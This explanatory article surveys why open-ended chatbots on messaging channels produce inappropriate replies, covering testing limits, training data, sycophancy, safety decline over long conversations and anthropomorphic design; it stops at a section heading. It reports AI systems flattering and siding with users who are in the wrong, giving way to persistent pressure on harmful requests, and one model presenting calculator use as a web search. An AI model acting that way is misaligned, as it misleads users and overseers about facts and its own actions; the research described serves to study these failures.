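# Inappropriate content and behaviour in open-ended chatbots on messaging channels

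## What makes an open-ended chatbot different from static software?

An open-ended conversational agent (chatbot) is a program that accepts free-form messages on any subject and composes its own replies. Messaging channels are the services where people and chatbots exchange messages, whether in a private thread, a family group chat, the replies under a public post or a company's support account. A chatbot's operator is the company or person that offers it to users, and may not have built the underlying model. Because nobody writes the replies in advance, a chatbot can send an insult, a false promise or dangerous advice that no employee has seen. An early and famous case is Microsoft's Tay, which the company shut down in March 2016 over its offensive language.

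### One late parcel, four kinds of software

In static software, somebody wrote or listed the possible outputs before release. Suppose a customer is waiting for a birthday present that is two days late. They type the order number into the shop's tracking page, which shows the word "Delayed", a date and the name of a depot. A developer put "Delayed" on a short list of statuses months earlier, and only the date and depot come fresh from the carrier's database. The customer cannot mention the birthday, because the page has no field for it.

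A scripted bot is static software, even though it puts the same kind of content into a conversation. When a customer taps "Where is my order?" or types a word that the script covers, the bot replies with a sentence that a copywriter finished before launch. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) analysed design choices for a stroke survivors' chatbot under European law in *Reaching the last mile?*, and point out that staff can review and document every reply of a rule-based bot in advance. Such a bot needs a great deal of scripting, since people phrase the same question in so many ways.

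A customer can write anything to an intent-based bot, for instance that a present hasn't arrived and the party is on Saturday. A classifier assigns the message to one of a fixed set of purposes, which developers call intents. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) gives "Order Status" and "Billing Issue" as typical ones. Følstad, Law and van As (2024) explain in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot* that the bot returns the reply its makers prepared for the predicted intent, and that a large customer service bot may have several thousand intents. If the classifier wrongly picks a refund intent, the customer gets an irrelevant answer, but one that somebody at the company approved.

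A generative chatbot composes each reply after the customer's message arrives, rather than choosing from a list. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. The reply might give the parcel's status, sympathise about the party and offer to refund the delivery fee. Nobody at the shop wrote that offer, and the shop may have no such policy. Engineers trained the model, the operator gave it general instructions and the customer's wording shaped the rest, so it is hard to say who wrote the reply.

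Many products mix these designs. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a report for the American research organisation MITRE, describes bots that answer high-stakes questions with preapproved replies and leave everything else to the language model. It also describes retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program searches a collection of documents and then composes a reply from the best matches. This ties the answer only loosely to text that someone has checked, because the search becomes less likely to find every relevant document as the collection grows, and the model can still misstate the documents it receives.

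Marsfeldt and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as excluding purely rule-based bots but covering any bot that uses machine learning. On that reading, the Act treats scripted and intent-based bots differently, even though people write the replies of both. For anyone who must vouch for a bot's content, the change from human-written to generated replies matters more. The same researchers knew of no purely generative model certified as a medical device in Europe, but Prof. Valmed, a retrieval-based chatbot for clinical decisions, had obtained certification.

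### Where the messages go

The same reply can do very different damage depending on the channel that carries it. Individual services set their own rules, but the usual arrangements look like this:

| Channel | Who can write | Who can read | What stays on record | Can the bot write first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private thread | One user and the bot | The user and, in most designs, the operator | The thread, until someone deletes it | Often, once the user has opened the thread |
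| Group chat | All members and the bot | All members, including those who never addressed the bot | A shared history that mixes several people's messages | Sometimes, depending on the group's settings |
| Public replies | Usually anyone with an account | Anyone, journalists included | Public posts, and other people's screenshots after a deletion | Yes, if the operator lets the account post unprompted |
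| Company account | The customer, the bot and any staff who take over | The customer and the company | The thread, often alongside the customer's orders | Often, for notices such as a delivery update |

Companion chatbots, which operators offer as a friend, partner or character, work mostly in private threads, where only the user sees a bad reply. In a group, a bad reply also reaches people who never asked the bot anything. Stanley and Lettie cite an incident in which Meta's chatbot commented in a parents' support group and described an invented child as its own.

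On a messaging channel, a user can scroll back through months of messages, but the chatbot's model receives only the part of that history that the operator's software sends with each new message. A reply may therefore contradict an earlier message that the user can still see.

A chatbot's message also comes across differently when the bot writes first. Marsfeldt and colleagues distinguish reactive bots, which only answer, from proactive ones, which also send unprompted messages. The triggers they list range from the same tip of the day for every user to a prediction that a particular patient is about to run out of a prescription. In their analysis, unsolicited advice can strengthen the impression that someone intended the bot to guide the patient's health, though it does not by itself make the bot a medical device. The tracking page, by contrast, does nothing until the customer opens it.

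### Instigator, yea-sayer and impostor

Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, sorted the harm that chatbots do into three effects. They focused on "end-to-end" systems, which learn to produce a reply directly from a message without first identifying an intent. They were comparing these systems with language models outside conversation, not with forms or menus.

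The instigator effect, or Tay effect, occurs when the chatbot itself produces harmful content. In a mild example, the social bot Alana read out part of a news article saying that Santa Claus is "definitely dead". The researchers use this case to show that harmfulness can depend on the audience, since the statement wouldn't bother most adults but would bother a parent with a small child in the room.

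In the yea-sayer effect, the chatbot agrees with harmful content from the user or responds badly to it. When testers told Microsoft's chatbot Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women" with a sad face. Dinan and colleagues also call this the ELIZA effect, after Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which repeated users' own phrases back to them. Elsewhere, the term usually means people's readiness to believe that a program understands. A reviewer can't judge a reply like "I agree with you!" without seeing the message before it, because the reply is harmless on its own.

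The impostor effect occurs when a system gives unsafe advice in a situation that needs an expert. In an earlier study of voice assistants, a participant told Apple's Siri about taking the opioid painkiller OxyContin and asked how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until then. The researchers judged that the misunderstanding could have been fatal, although the exchange contained no offensive words. *SafetyKit* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) widened the category to cover any false impression of a system's nature or capabilities that could lead to harm. This includes a chatbot passing for human and the case of the imaginary child in the parents' group.

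None of the three effects requires a generative model. Siri's alarm was an ordinary function used in the wrong situation, and Dinan and colleagues also got unsafe replies from Kuki, a largely scripted bot. A person can approve a scripted reply without foreseeing every message it might answer. A scripted bot that accepts free text therefore differs from an open-ended chatbot in degree. The contrast is sharpest with forms and menus, which restrict both what users can enter and what the software can return.

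### Technical and social errors

A technical error is a failure to carry out the task, such as giving a wrong appointment time or no answer at all. Følstad and colleagues trace most conversational breakdowns in intent-based bots to such errors, where the bot either wrongly predicts what the user wants or fails to recognise an intent it covers. In both cases, the correct answer is on the bot's list of intents, so a tester can count the errors.

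A social error is an output that breaks a social norm, such as an insult, even if the program ran as built. Robotics researchers have also distinguished social errors from technical failures. In *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015) examined 201 recordings of people with robots, including a robot bartender and a robot that asked passers-by for directions, and found both. A robot might have a technical failure, such as dropping an object while grasping it, or violate a social norm by asking for directions again after a person had given them correctly and the robot had acknowledged them.

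They explained the difference with two terms from research on human error. An execution failure is the right action done wrongly, like the dropped object, while a planning failure is the wrong action done correctly. In the recordings, breaches of social norms often came from planning failures. For example, the robot that repeated its question was working properly, including its microphone and speech, but the question was out of place.

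The study compared robot errors with one another and involved no chatbots, but the reasoning also applies to a program log, the record that software keeps of its own operations. If the shop's generative chatbot answered the parcel question with a sneer about people who leave birthday shopping to the last minute, the log would show that a message arrived, the model returned text and the channel delivered it. It would contain no error code, and a kind reply would leave the same entries. With static software, a developer can compare an output with the list of permitted ones. To find the chatbot's sneer, somebody has to read the reply or run a second program that scores its tone, and the operator must first decide what counts as rude.

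Some failures are of both kinds. A chatbot that invents a refund gets company policy wrong and, in the customer's eyes, also breaks a promise.

### Why people take a program's words socially

A sneering message from a program hurts only if the reader takes it, at some level, as coming from somebody. The main claim of a Stanford University research programme called "computers are social actors" is that people do take it this way. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) drew on thirty-five studies that took findings about how people treat each other and replaced one of the people with a computer or a screen. It concluded that people respond socially to media even while believing that it is unreasonable to do so. *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995), a study with 48 participants, found that a minimal set of cues gave a computer a "personality",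 and that people responded to it as they would to a similar human one. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules, including gender stereotypes, to computers without reflection.

The best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. Students took a lesson and a test on a desktop computer, which then praised its own teaching. Some students rated the computer on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as though the students were being polite to the computer. The experiment compared two computers, with about ten people in each group.

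That result did not replicate when Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups. Her explanation is that the effect belongs to new technology and fades as people get used to it. She cites a study in which people chatted with a bot over three weeks and rated it as less likeable and less intimate with each conversation. She also allows that participants today may assume the two machines share data, and so might have been polite to both. The original result may also have been due to chance, since the groups were small. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the effect will apply to current chatbots, which are still new and give off stronger social cues than a desktop computer. That prediction is sensible, but the failed replication is a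 reason to test it directly on chatbots.

In *Living up to the chatbot hype*, Araujo (2018) asked people to change the delivery address of a fictitious flower order in a messaging window, and analysed 175 responses. Some participants dealt with "Emma", which wrote informally and exchanged hellos and goodbyes. Others dealt with "ChatBotX", which used formal, computer-like language and the commands "start" and "quit". People rated Emma as more human-like, even when asked outright whether the bot was human-like or machine-like. A human name and casual speech were enough to encourage anthropomorphism, the treatment of a thing as if it had human traits. The two bots did not differ overall on social presence, the feeling that another being is there. Araujo suggests that a dialogue in a messaging window may be enough to create that feeling, whatever the bot's manner.

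An earlier study of websites had found that people gave a site human qualities such as friendliness while denying that they saw it as human. Araujo's participants seemed to have less trouble admitting that they saw a chatbot as human, and from this he argues that users may see chatbots as "a different type of interaction partner" from websites and computers. This is only a suggestion, because his experiment compared a human-like bot with a machine-like one, and no participant used a website for the same task. Dinan and colleagues nonetheless rely on it when they presume that chatbots raise different safety problems from other language software.

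If he is right, an offensive reply from a chatbot could set off judgements that a broken form does not. One is mind perception, how far people see a thing as able to think, plan or feel. Another is attribution, a judgement of who or what caused an outcome. People might blame the chatbot, its operator or the firm that trained the model. There may also be moral spillover, in which a judgement about one agent changes how people judge others of its kind, so that one rude chatbot puts a customer off all chatbots. The remaining questions are why open-ended chatbots produce inappropriate content and behaviour even when the program runs as built, and how users, onlookers, the press, courts and platforms react to these failures compared with faults in static software.

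## Why does free-form input let inappropriate content through?

Before a shop launches a menu bot, its testers can try everything a customer could do with it. A menu with six levels and five choices at each level has 5⁶, or 15,625, paths, and a short program can check them all. Testers can't check every input to a bot that accepts free text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of twenty words. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber any test set, and customers also misspell words, switch languages and write messages of other lengths.

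Small changes of wording can change a generative chatbot's answer, so one test for each meaning may not be enough. For *SafetyKit*, Dinan and colleagues sent five chatbots the same hateful claims in three wordings: "X are Y", "X are usually Y" and "I think X are Y". One bot's replies ranged from strong agreement to mild disagreement. For the four neural bots, which had learned to reply from examples, a tool that scores the mood of a text gave all three replies the same label only 29% to 57% of the time. The figure for Kuki, the largely scripted bot, was 93%.

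Even the same message can get different replies, because a language model normally picks each word partly at random. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a given message produces a given behaviour. They found that many messages, including hostile ones that the model refuses almost every time, have a small but nonzero elicitation probability. A message that the model refuses once in testing can therefore still produce inappropriate content when it is sent again.

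The number of possible conversations multiplies with each further message. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) allowed only two alternative messages at each step, from either the chatbot or a simulated user. Eleven steps produced 2,048 complete conversations, and they could not practically check every path beyond that depth. Such tests can find errors but, as Dinan and colleagues point out, cannot prove that none remain.

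### Rare failures at large scale

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot sends a million replies a day and one in 10,000 is bad. It would then send about 100 bad replies a day. A user who receives 1,000 replies would have a chance of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, of seeing at least one. A tester who read 1,000 replies before launch would therefore have about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad reply, the tester would need to read about 30,000.

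Jones and colleagues describe a much larger gap in practice, between test sets of hundreds to thousands of messages and models that handle billions a day. They also drop the assumption that every message is equally risky. If *n* messages have elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₙ*, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*), and a few messages with high probabilities often account for most of it. The 9.5% is therefore an average that may fit very few users. The risk may be almost zero for a user who only asks about parcels and much higher for one who writes in a crisis.

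Testers can estimate risks that a small test set would miss by extrapolating from it. They measure how likely each test message is to elicit the unwanted behaviour, track how fast the highest probabilities rise as the set grows, and extend that trend to a larger number of messages. When misuse was forecast from 900 messages to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of messages as the testers did.

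OpenAI tests models under conditions closer to real use by replaying old conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company's researchers took about 1.3 million past ChatGPT conversations, removed a reply and had a newer model write another. They compared the rate of bad behaviour in these replies with the rate after release. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator and present this to the user as a search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and a real rate of 35.2.

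OpenAI says even this method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In the hypothetical service above, a fault at that rate would still occur five times a day.

The same arithmetic applies to a filter, a second program that checks each reply before the user sees it. Suppose it catches 95% of bad replies and wrongly blocks 0.5% of good ones. It then lets through 5 of the day's 100 bad replies and blocks about 5,000 of the 999,900 good ones, so roughly 98% of the replies it blocks are harmless. This happens even if the filter isn't especially poor, because bad replies are so rare that a small error rate on good replies produces far more wrong blocks than correct ones.

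### Harmful patterns in the training text

The oldest explanation for bad replies is the training text. Developers train the model to predict the next word in a large collection of writing, which for early chatbots often included posts from Twitter and the discussion site Reddit. If insults often follow a certain kind of remark in that collection, the model becomes more likely to produce an insult when a user writes something similar. Developers can't fix this by deleting a line of code, because nobody wrote the insult into the program.

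Dinan and colleagues cite evidence that models can amplify as well as repeat the stereotypes in their training text, and warn against looking for causes only in the data. Design choices and evaluation methods also matter. Developers often score chatbots on how human or engaging they seem, but these scores don't measure harm. Cleaning the data helps only partly. Dinan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model trained on filtered text was less offensive but still answered abusive users in a way that readers could take as flirting, and sometimes aggressively.

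The *SafetyKit* tests of 2022 measured how much a chatbot's replies depend on the user's message. Dinan and colleagues sent 180 messages of four kinds to each of Microsoft's DialoGPT, OpenAI's GPT-2, Kuki and two sizes of Facebook's BlenderBot. Three automatic tools judged the replies: a list of offensive words, the toxicity-scoring service Perspective, and a classifier trained on conversations. The table gives the percentage of replies that at least one tool flagged.

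| Chatbot | Innocuous messages | Twitter posts | Offensive messages | Messages meant to provoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot (small) | 1.1 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 19.4 |
| BlenderBot (large) | 2.8 | 15.0 | 28.3 | 23.3 |
| DialoGPT | 8.9 | 13.3 | 44.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-2 | 12.8 | 11.1 | 40.6 | 36.1 |
| Kuki | 6.1 | 9.4 | 26.7 | 9.4 |

Every bot did worse on offensive messages than on innocuous ones. When all three tools flagged a reply from the largely scripted Kuki, the bot had often repeated some or all of the user's own words. A script that quotes its input can therefore send text its writers never approved.

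The tools missed many unsafe messages. On 500 examples labelled by people, 94% of the word list's flags were correct, but it found only 7% of the unsafe messages. Perspective found 35% and the classifier found 49%, though about three in ten of the classifier's flags were false alarms. This may also explain why four of the five bots appear to improve in the last column. Provocative messages tend to be subtler, and either the bots or the tools may have failed to recognise the offence. The table is more useful for roughly comparing the bots than for counting bad replies.

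### Replies that are harmful only in context

A model can answer a hateful message with "I agree with you!" even if it has never learned any hateful language. Agreement is a common way to continue a friendly conversation, so the model gives it a high probability whatever the user has just said. A filter that checks only the reply, such as a word list, will not catch it.

For this reason, Dinan and colleagues expect better data to reduce the instigator effect more than the yea-sayer and impostor effects. To avoid those two, a system has to recognise what kind of situation it is in. For example, "Go for it!" is a suitable reply to a user who is about to start running, but it could be dangerous for one who is about to stop taking heart medication.

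*SafetyKit* also tested for the yea-sayer effect. Dinan and colleagues combined 17 social groups, ten negative adjectives and the three wordings into 510 hateful messages, then used four tools to judge whether each reply agreed, with conflicting results. Over half of DialoGPT's replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted", a phrase typical of Reddit, where readers vote on comments, and then agreed with the user. One tool checked for negative words and counted "don't" as disagreement. The mood scorer rated most of the replies as positive, while a classifier that also took the user's message as input marked most of them as offensive.

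That last tool matched human judgement best in a check of 75 replies, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.22 for the mood scorer. The search for negative words did no better than chance. By the best tool's count, the share of offensive replies ranged from 22% for the small BlenderBot to 89% for GPT-2, with Kuki at 75%. The human judges also had doubts about the exercise because they had to mark replies such as "I'm not sure what you mean by that" as not agreeing, even though confusion is a poor answer to a hateful claim.

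*SafetyKit* contained no test for the impostor effect, on the grounds that the right answer depends too much on the emergency and the user. It recommended detecting emergencies and sending advice written by experts.

### Training that rewards agreement

All five of those chatbots are now obsolete. Current models go through a further stage of training, in which developers steer the model towards replies that human raters prefer. This makes models more useful, but it can also cause the yea-sayer effect in a new way. For example, a rater might compare two replies to a user's account of a quarrel, one that takes the user's side and one that suggests an apology. If raters tend to prefer the first, the training makes such replies more likely in later conversations. Researchers call the resulting excess of agreement and flattery "sycophancy".

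*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured sycophancy in 11 models. One set of messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 cases in which the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong, and the models told the writer they were not in 51% of these cases. Another set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, including deception and self-harm, and the models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

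In the version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columns, whose writers had no personal obligation to the person asking. A friend might have been gentler, so the gap between chatbots and the people users would otherwise ask could be smaller.

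The study also supports the first step of the mechanism, that people prefer agreement. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with one willing to disagree. People rated the agreeable bot's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They were also more convinced afterwards that they had been right. Training a chatbot on ratings like these would probably make it more agreeable, although the experiments did not test this by training a model.

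More recent models still have the problem. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in 390 conversations designed to elicit agreement. A language model played the user and adapted to each reply over five exchanges. In a typical case, a team lead insists that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The chatbot may first point out that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. It fails if it then says the delay was deliberate after the user asks it to take their side without offering new evidence.

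The failure rate ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The most common fault was giving way to pressure, and models failed most often in conversations about family and friends. Where the researchers had two versions of a scenario, they preferred the one that another model had already failed, so these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. They do show that it is still easy to get models to agree with users. An instruction to put accuracy first sharply reduced this agreement in every model, but most then ignored or dismissed users' feelings more often.

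### Decline over long conversations

In the *FIGS* conversations, 94% of the failures that the judging program cited came after the chatbot's first reply. Testing the chatbot with single messages would have missed nearly all of them. These later failures occur partly because the model receives its own earlier replies with each new message, so it bases its next answer partly on any mistake or concession it has already made.

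In the largest demonstration, which used ordinary tasks, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces (*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*). One was a school problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if some of them keep melting. A simulated user first asked how long it would be before the boy was ready, then supplied the numbers one message at a time. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the same model received the full instruction at once.

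When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the task had lost little information. The models were also not much less able when the pieces came in separate messages. Their best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with guesses and rely on those guesses even after the user had supplied the facts. The effect appeared with as few as two messages.

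Researchers disagree about why models perform worse in conversations that span several messages. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a gap between what users mean and what the model takes them to mean, rather than a lack of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, write that even the most advanced models show the drop, but they trained smaller models to recover 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, so a permanent limit seems unlikely. However, all three studies concern technical errors, and a model that learns to avoid those may still give in to a persistent user.

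Salmani and Lewis tested three openly available models for harmful content, using one request for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a persistent user, and a fixed classifier judged every reply. The classifier rated 85% to 100% of first replies as safe. The range was 38% to 61% by the eleventh message after the opening request, and 15% to 44% by the 101st.

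Over the long conversations, the chatbot's replies kept getting worse even as the classifier rated the simulated user's messages as safer. Salmani and Lewis take this to suggest that earlier concessions in the conversation history encourage further ones, though they allow that the classifier may have missed harmful aims behind mild wording. The evidence comes from only two requests and one classifier, and few customers will press a harmful request fifty times. But the decline began around the third or fourth message, and some users will certainly get that far.

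*TAF-MED* (2026) tested a more everyday danger, people who say they intend to treat themselves. This is the impostor effect, for which *SafetyKit* had no test. Of 4,000 three-reply conversations, 71.6% contained at least one unsafe answer. This percentage partly reflects the number of replies, since a chatbot with a constant 10% failure rate per reply will fail at least once in 41% of five-reply conversations.

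The results for each reply also show a real decline in safety. At most 27% of first replies were unsafe, compared with 63% of second replies. First replies were also a poor guide to later ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini, 26% against 34%. But among conversations that began safely, 96% of Gemini's later became unsafe, compared with 71% of GPT-5.4 Mini's.

The effect of conversation length depends on the model and the setting. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) used yes-or-no questions and found that misleading information made the Qwen2.5 model slightly less accurate as conversations grew longer. The model also became less likely to answer that it didn't know. A DeepSeek model in the same test stayed as accurate and gave that answer more often.

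Agreement and length may also reinforce each other. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) explores this with a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user who starts out undecided about a claim. In simulated 100-round conversations, more agreeable chatbots more often led the user into a delusional spiral, a growing confidence in something false. The simulation shows how such a spiral could arise even when the user reasons perfectly, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to real people.

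### Learning from users after release

Some older chatbots could also pick up inappropriate content from users because they kept learning after launch. They stored what users wrote and drew on it in later replies, so a group of hostile users could supply abuse that the bot would then repeat to strangers. Tay is the usual example, although some of its offensive posts came from users asking it to repeat their words. This kind of learning also undermines testing, because the chatbot keeps changing after testers approve it.

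Developers now usually train a model, test it and leave it unchanged until the next version. Users' ratings and conversations can still become training material for a later model, which the developer can test before release. Those ratings may reflect the preference for agreement that Cheng and colleagues measured, so a later model can learn flattery from them even if this slower process keeps out slurs.

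### Better models and more messages

There is good evidence for part of the claim that this problem is temporary and better models will solve it. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. It checked the replies for nine kinds of undesirable social behaviour, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong and failing to correct someone who thinks the chatbot is a person. The lowest failure rate fell from 27.2% of checks for a model released in April 2026 to 13.8% for one released that September. Within 19 months, xAI's models went from the worst result, 67.3%, to the best.

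Other models improved less. The failure rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus models fell only from 30.8% to 28.6% between February and September 2026, and the rate for openly available models stayed at around 60%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 failed more of these checks than xAI's Grok 4.7, even though they beat it on a broad index of capability. Giving an earlier Claude model more time to reason made almost no difference. The researchers picked messages that tend to cause trouble, so a rate of 13.8% doesn't mean that one in seven ordinary replies is bad, but the rates are useful for comparing models.

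Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was appropriate but a later one was not. Grok 4.7 again did best, breaking at least one rule in 39% of these conversations, compared with 32% of the opening messages. Some of that increase comes from counting several replies instead of one. The researchers had kept these conversations private, so training on published test questions can't explain the newer models' good results.

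The total number of bad replies can rise even as the failure rate falls, because the total is the rate multiplied by the number of replies. To continue the invented example, suppose that a new model cuts the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and that the service grows from one million replies a day to 20 million. The daily number of bad replies doubles, from 100 to 200, while the chance that a user who receives 1,000 replies sees at least one bad one drops from 9.5% to about 1%. The objection is therefore right about the individual user, who is much safer, but the situation is worse for the operator and for anyone who counts incidents in the news.

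The menu bot's 15,625 paths stay the same however many customers use it, and once a developer corrects a wrong sentence, nobody sees it again. But when an open-ended chatbot becomes more popular or more capable, people send it new kinds of messages. OpenAI lists this among the limits of its replay method, because old conversations may not resemble those that a stronger model attracts. A new version can also introduce new faults. The calculator trick first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only new form of misbehaviour that OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT conversations it analysed.

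## How does human-like messaging change what is said?

Suppose the shop with the late parcel calls its chatbot Mia, adds a photograph and instructs the model to be cheerful. Customers will write things to Mia that they couldn't have typed into the tracking page, including jokes, secrets and insults. The model never receives the photograph, so the photograph can affect the replies only by changing what customers write. The instruction goes to the model with every message, so it directly changes how the replies are worded.

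### The cues in a message thread

A name or a voice can change the kind of abuse a bot receives. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) covers users' messages to three bots. Alana, which had a female name and voice, received significantly more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than CarbonBot, which had no gender markers, or a text version of ELIZA, whose name sounds female. The voice may therefore matter more than the name, though the bots also did different jobs. A name also affects the model once the operator writes it into the instructions, because the model then has a character to play and may invent details to fit.

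Language models also talk about themselves. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted human-like behaviours in GPT-4o's replies to simulated users. First-person pronouns such as "I" were far more frequent than any other sign of personhood. Apart from pronouns, the most common kind of behaviour was relationship building, followed by claims of inner states. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a program that answered "i trust you and i like you!" by thanking the user and suggesting that the feeling was mutual. Such claims can also provoke users. Sheryl Brahnam, a computer scientist who studies the abuse of conversational agents, argues in Emerj's *Calling Siri Names?* that an assistant which claims to have a boyfriend called Steve "invites all kind of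 abuse".

Users judge how human a chatbot seems mostly by how the conversation goes. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. When asked what had made it seem human or not, 32.1% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24.4% its grasp of their point of view and 22.5% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or a soul, although 75% rated the chatbot as conscious when asked about it in a questionnaire.

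The same researchers then tested versions of the chatbot on 2,400 people in six countries. The most human-like version had a human name and emoji, wrote casually, varied the speed and length of its replies, and asked warm follow-up questions. The least human-like had a robot emoji and a quick, neutral, factual style. People rated the first version 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale and wrote more to it. The chatbot also wrote more, though it wasn't instructed to, and each side's longer messages may have encouraged the other to write more. Because the name, picture, tone and timing changed together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

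A typing delay leaves the model's words unchanged but gives the conversation time to move on, so a joke sent without rechecking could arrive just after the user has reported a death in the family. *Proactive AI* (2026) describes a design that schedules delayed replies and bursts of short messages, then checks each one against the latest conversation before sending it.

A chatbot's memory affects what both it and the user say. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) cite research showing that memory influences how much users disclose. They also read the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects, without running them, and compared four companions with four task assistants. An assistant called GAIA accepts only users' own statements as evidence about them, while a companion called Miru also stores its model's impressions of them. If a user writes curtly because they are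 on a crowded train, such a companion might record that they are unfriendly and reply accordingly the next week. The user can't tell from the reply whether it is based on something they said or on the model's guess.

### What people write to a human-like chatbot

Luda, a Korean chatbot launched around the start of 2021, had the persona of a female student in her twenties and wrote like someone on a messaging app. In *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) collected 639 dialogues that users posted to an online forum in the first eight days of January 2021. They classified each dialogue by its content and by whether the user seemed to be testing the bot.

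| Apparent purpose | Share of posted dialogues |
|---|---|
| No test | 49.1% |
| Testing technical skill, for example with typos or repeated sentences | 17.8% |
| Drawing out opinions on social issues | 11.3% |
| Steering the bot as in a dating game, or "taming" it into submission | 10.0% |
| Testing its response to hate speech or sexual harassment | 8.5% |
| Looking for private information | 3.3% |

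About 42% of the dialogues with Luda were friendly or romantic, and 23% involved hate speech, contentious issues or sexual harassment. Some users avoided explicit words but still led the bot into sexual replies that its filter missed. Others asked an ordinary question, such as where to have a chicken dinner delivered, and received what looked like somebody's private information. In some dialogues Luda raised a controversial subject first, which astonished users who weren't testing it. People probably post their most surprising exchanges, so these percentages don't describe all of Luda's conversations. The study didn't compare Luda with a less human-like bot.

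A widely repeated figure is that 10% to 50% of interactions with conversational agents are abusive. Siegel's *The Ethical Implications of the Chatbot User Experience* attributes it to Brahnam, who gave it as an estimate in the Emerj interview. Her definition of abuse included any message that would be unacceptable between people and any use of an agent outside its role, such as a student chatting to a teaching bot about an unrelated topic. Brahnam names no dataset for the range in the interview, so it shouldn't be treated as a measured rate of insults.

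Data from Cercas Curry and colleagues are a better starting point for a company account. They include conversations with CarbonBot, which ran on Facebook Messenger and tried to persuade people to buy carbon offsets for their flights. At least three annotators judged each of 1,515 user messages to CarbonBot, and 6.7% of their labels marked abuse. The figures for two other chatbots, Alana and ELIZA, were 27.2% and 21.2%, but the researchers had selected those conversations for words likely to be offensive. New Statesman (2021) reports that about 5% of interactions with Amazon's Alexa were abusive, and that the share was much higher for Kuki, a chatbot that is more like a character.

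Abuse of chatbots is also more likely than abuse on social media to target the one being addressed. Across the three bots, 92% of abuse was aimed at the bot itself, while only 47% of the offensive tweets in one collection attacked the person addressed. Sexual harassment was the most common type of abuse against the bots.

These messages affect the output because chatbots reply worse to offensive messages than to innocuous ones, as the *SafetyKit* tests found. In a rare comparison with scripted software, *Let's Change the Subject* (2019) asked people to rate systems' replies to sexual harassment. Most models that had learned from data scored below rule-based and commercial systems. Polite refusals consistently scored well.

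### Training a model to be warm

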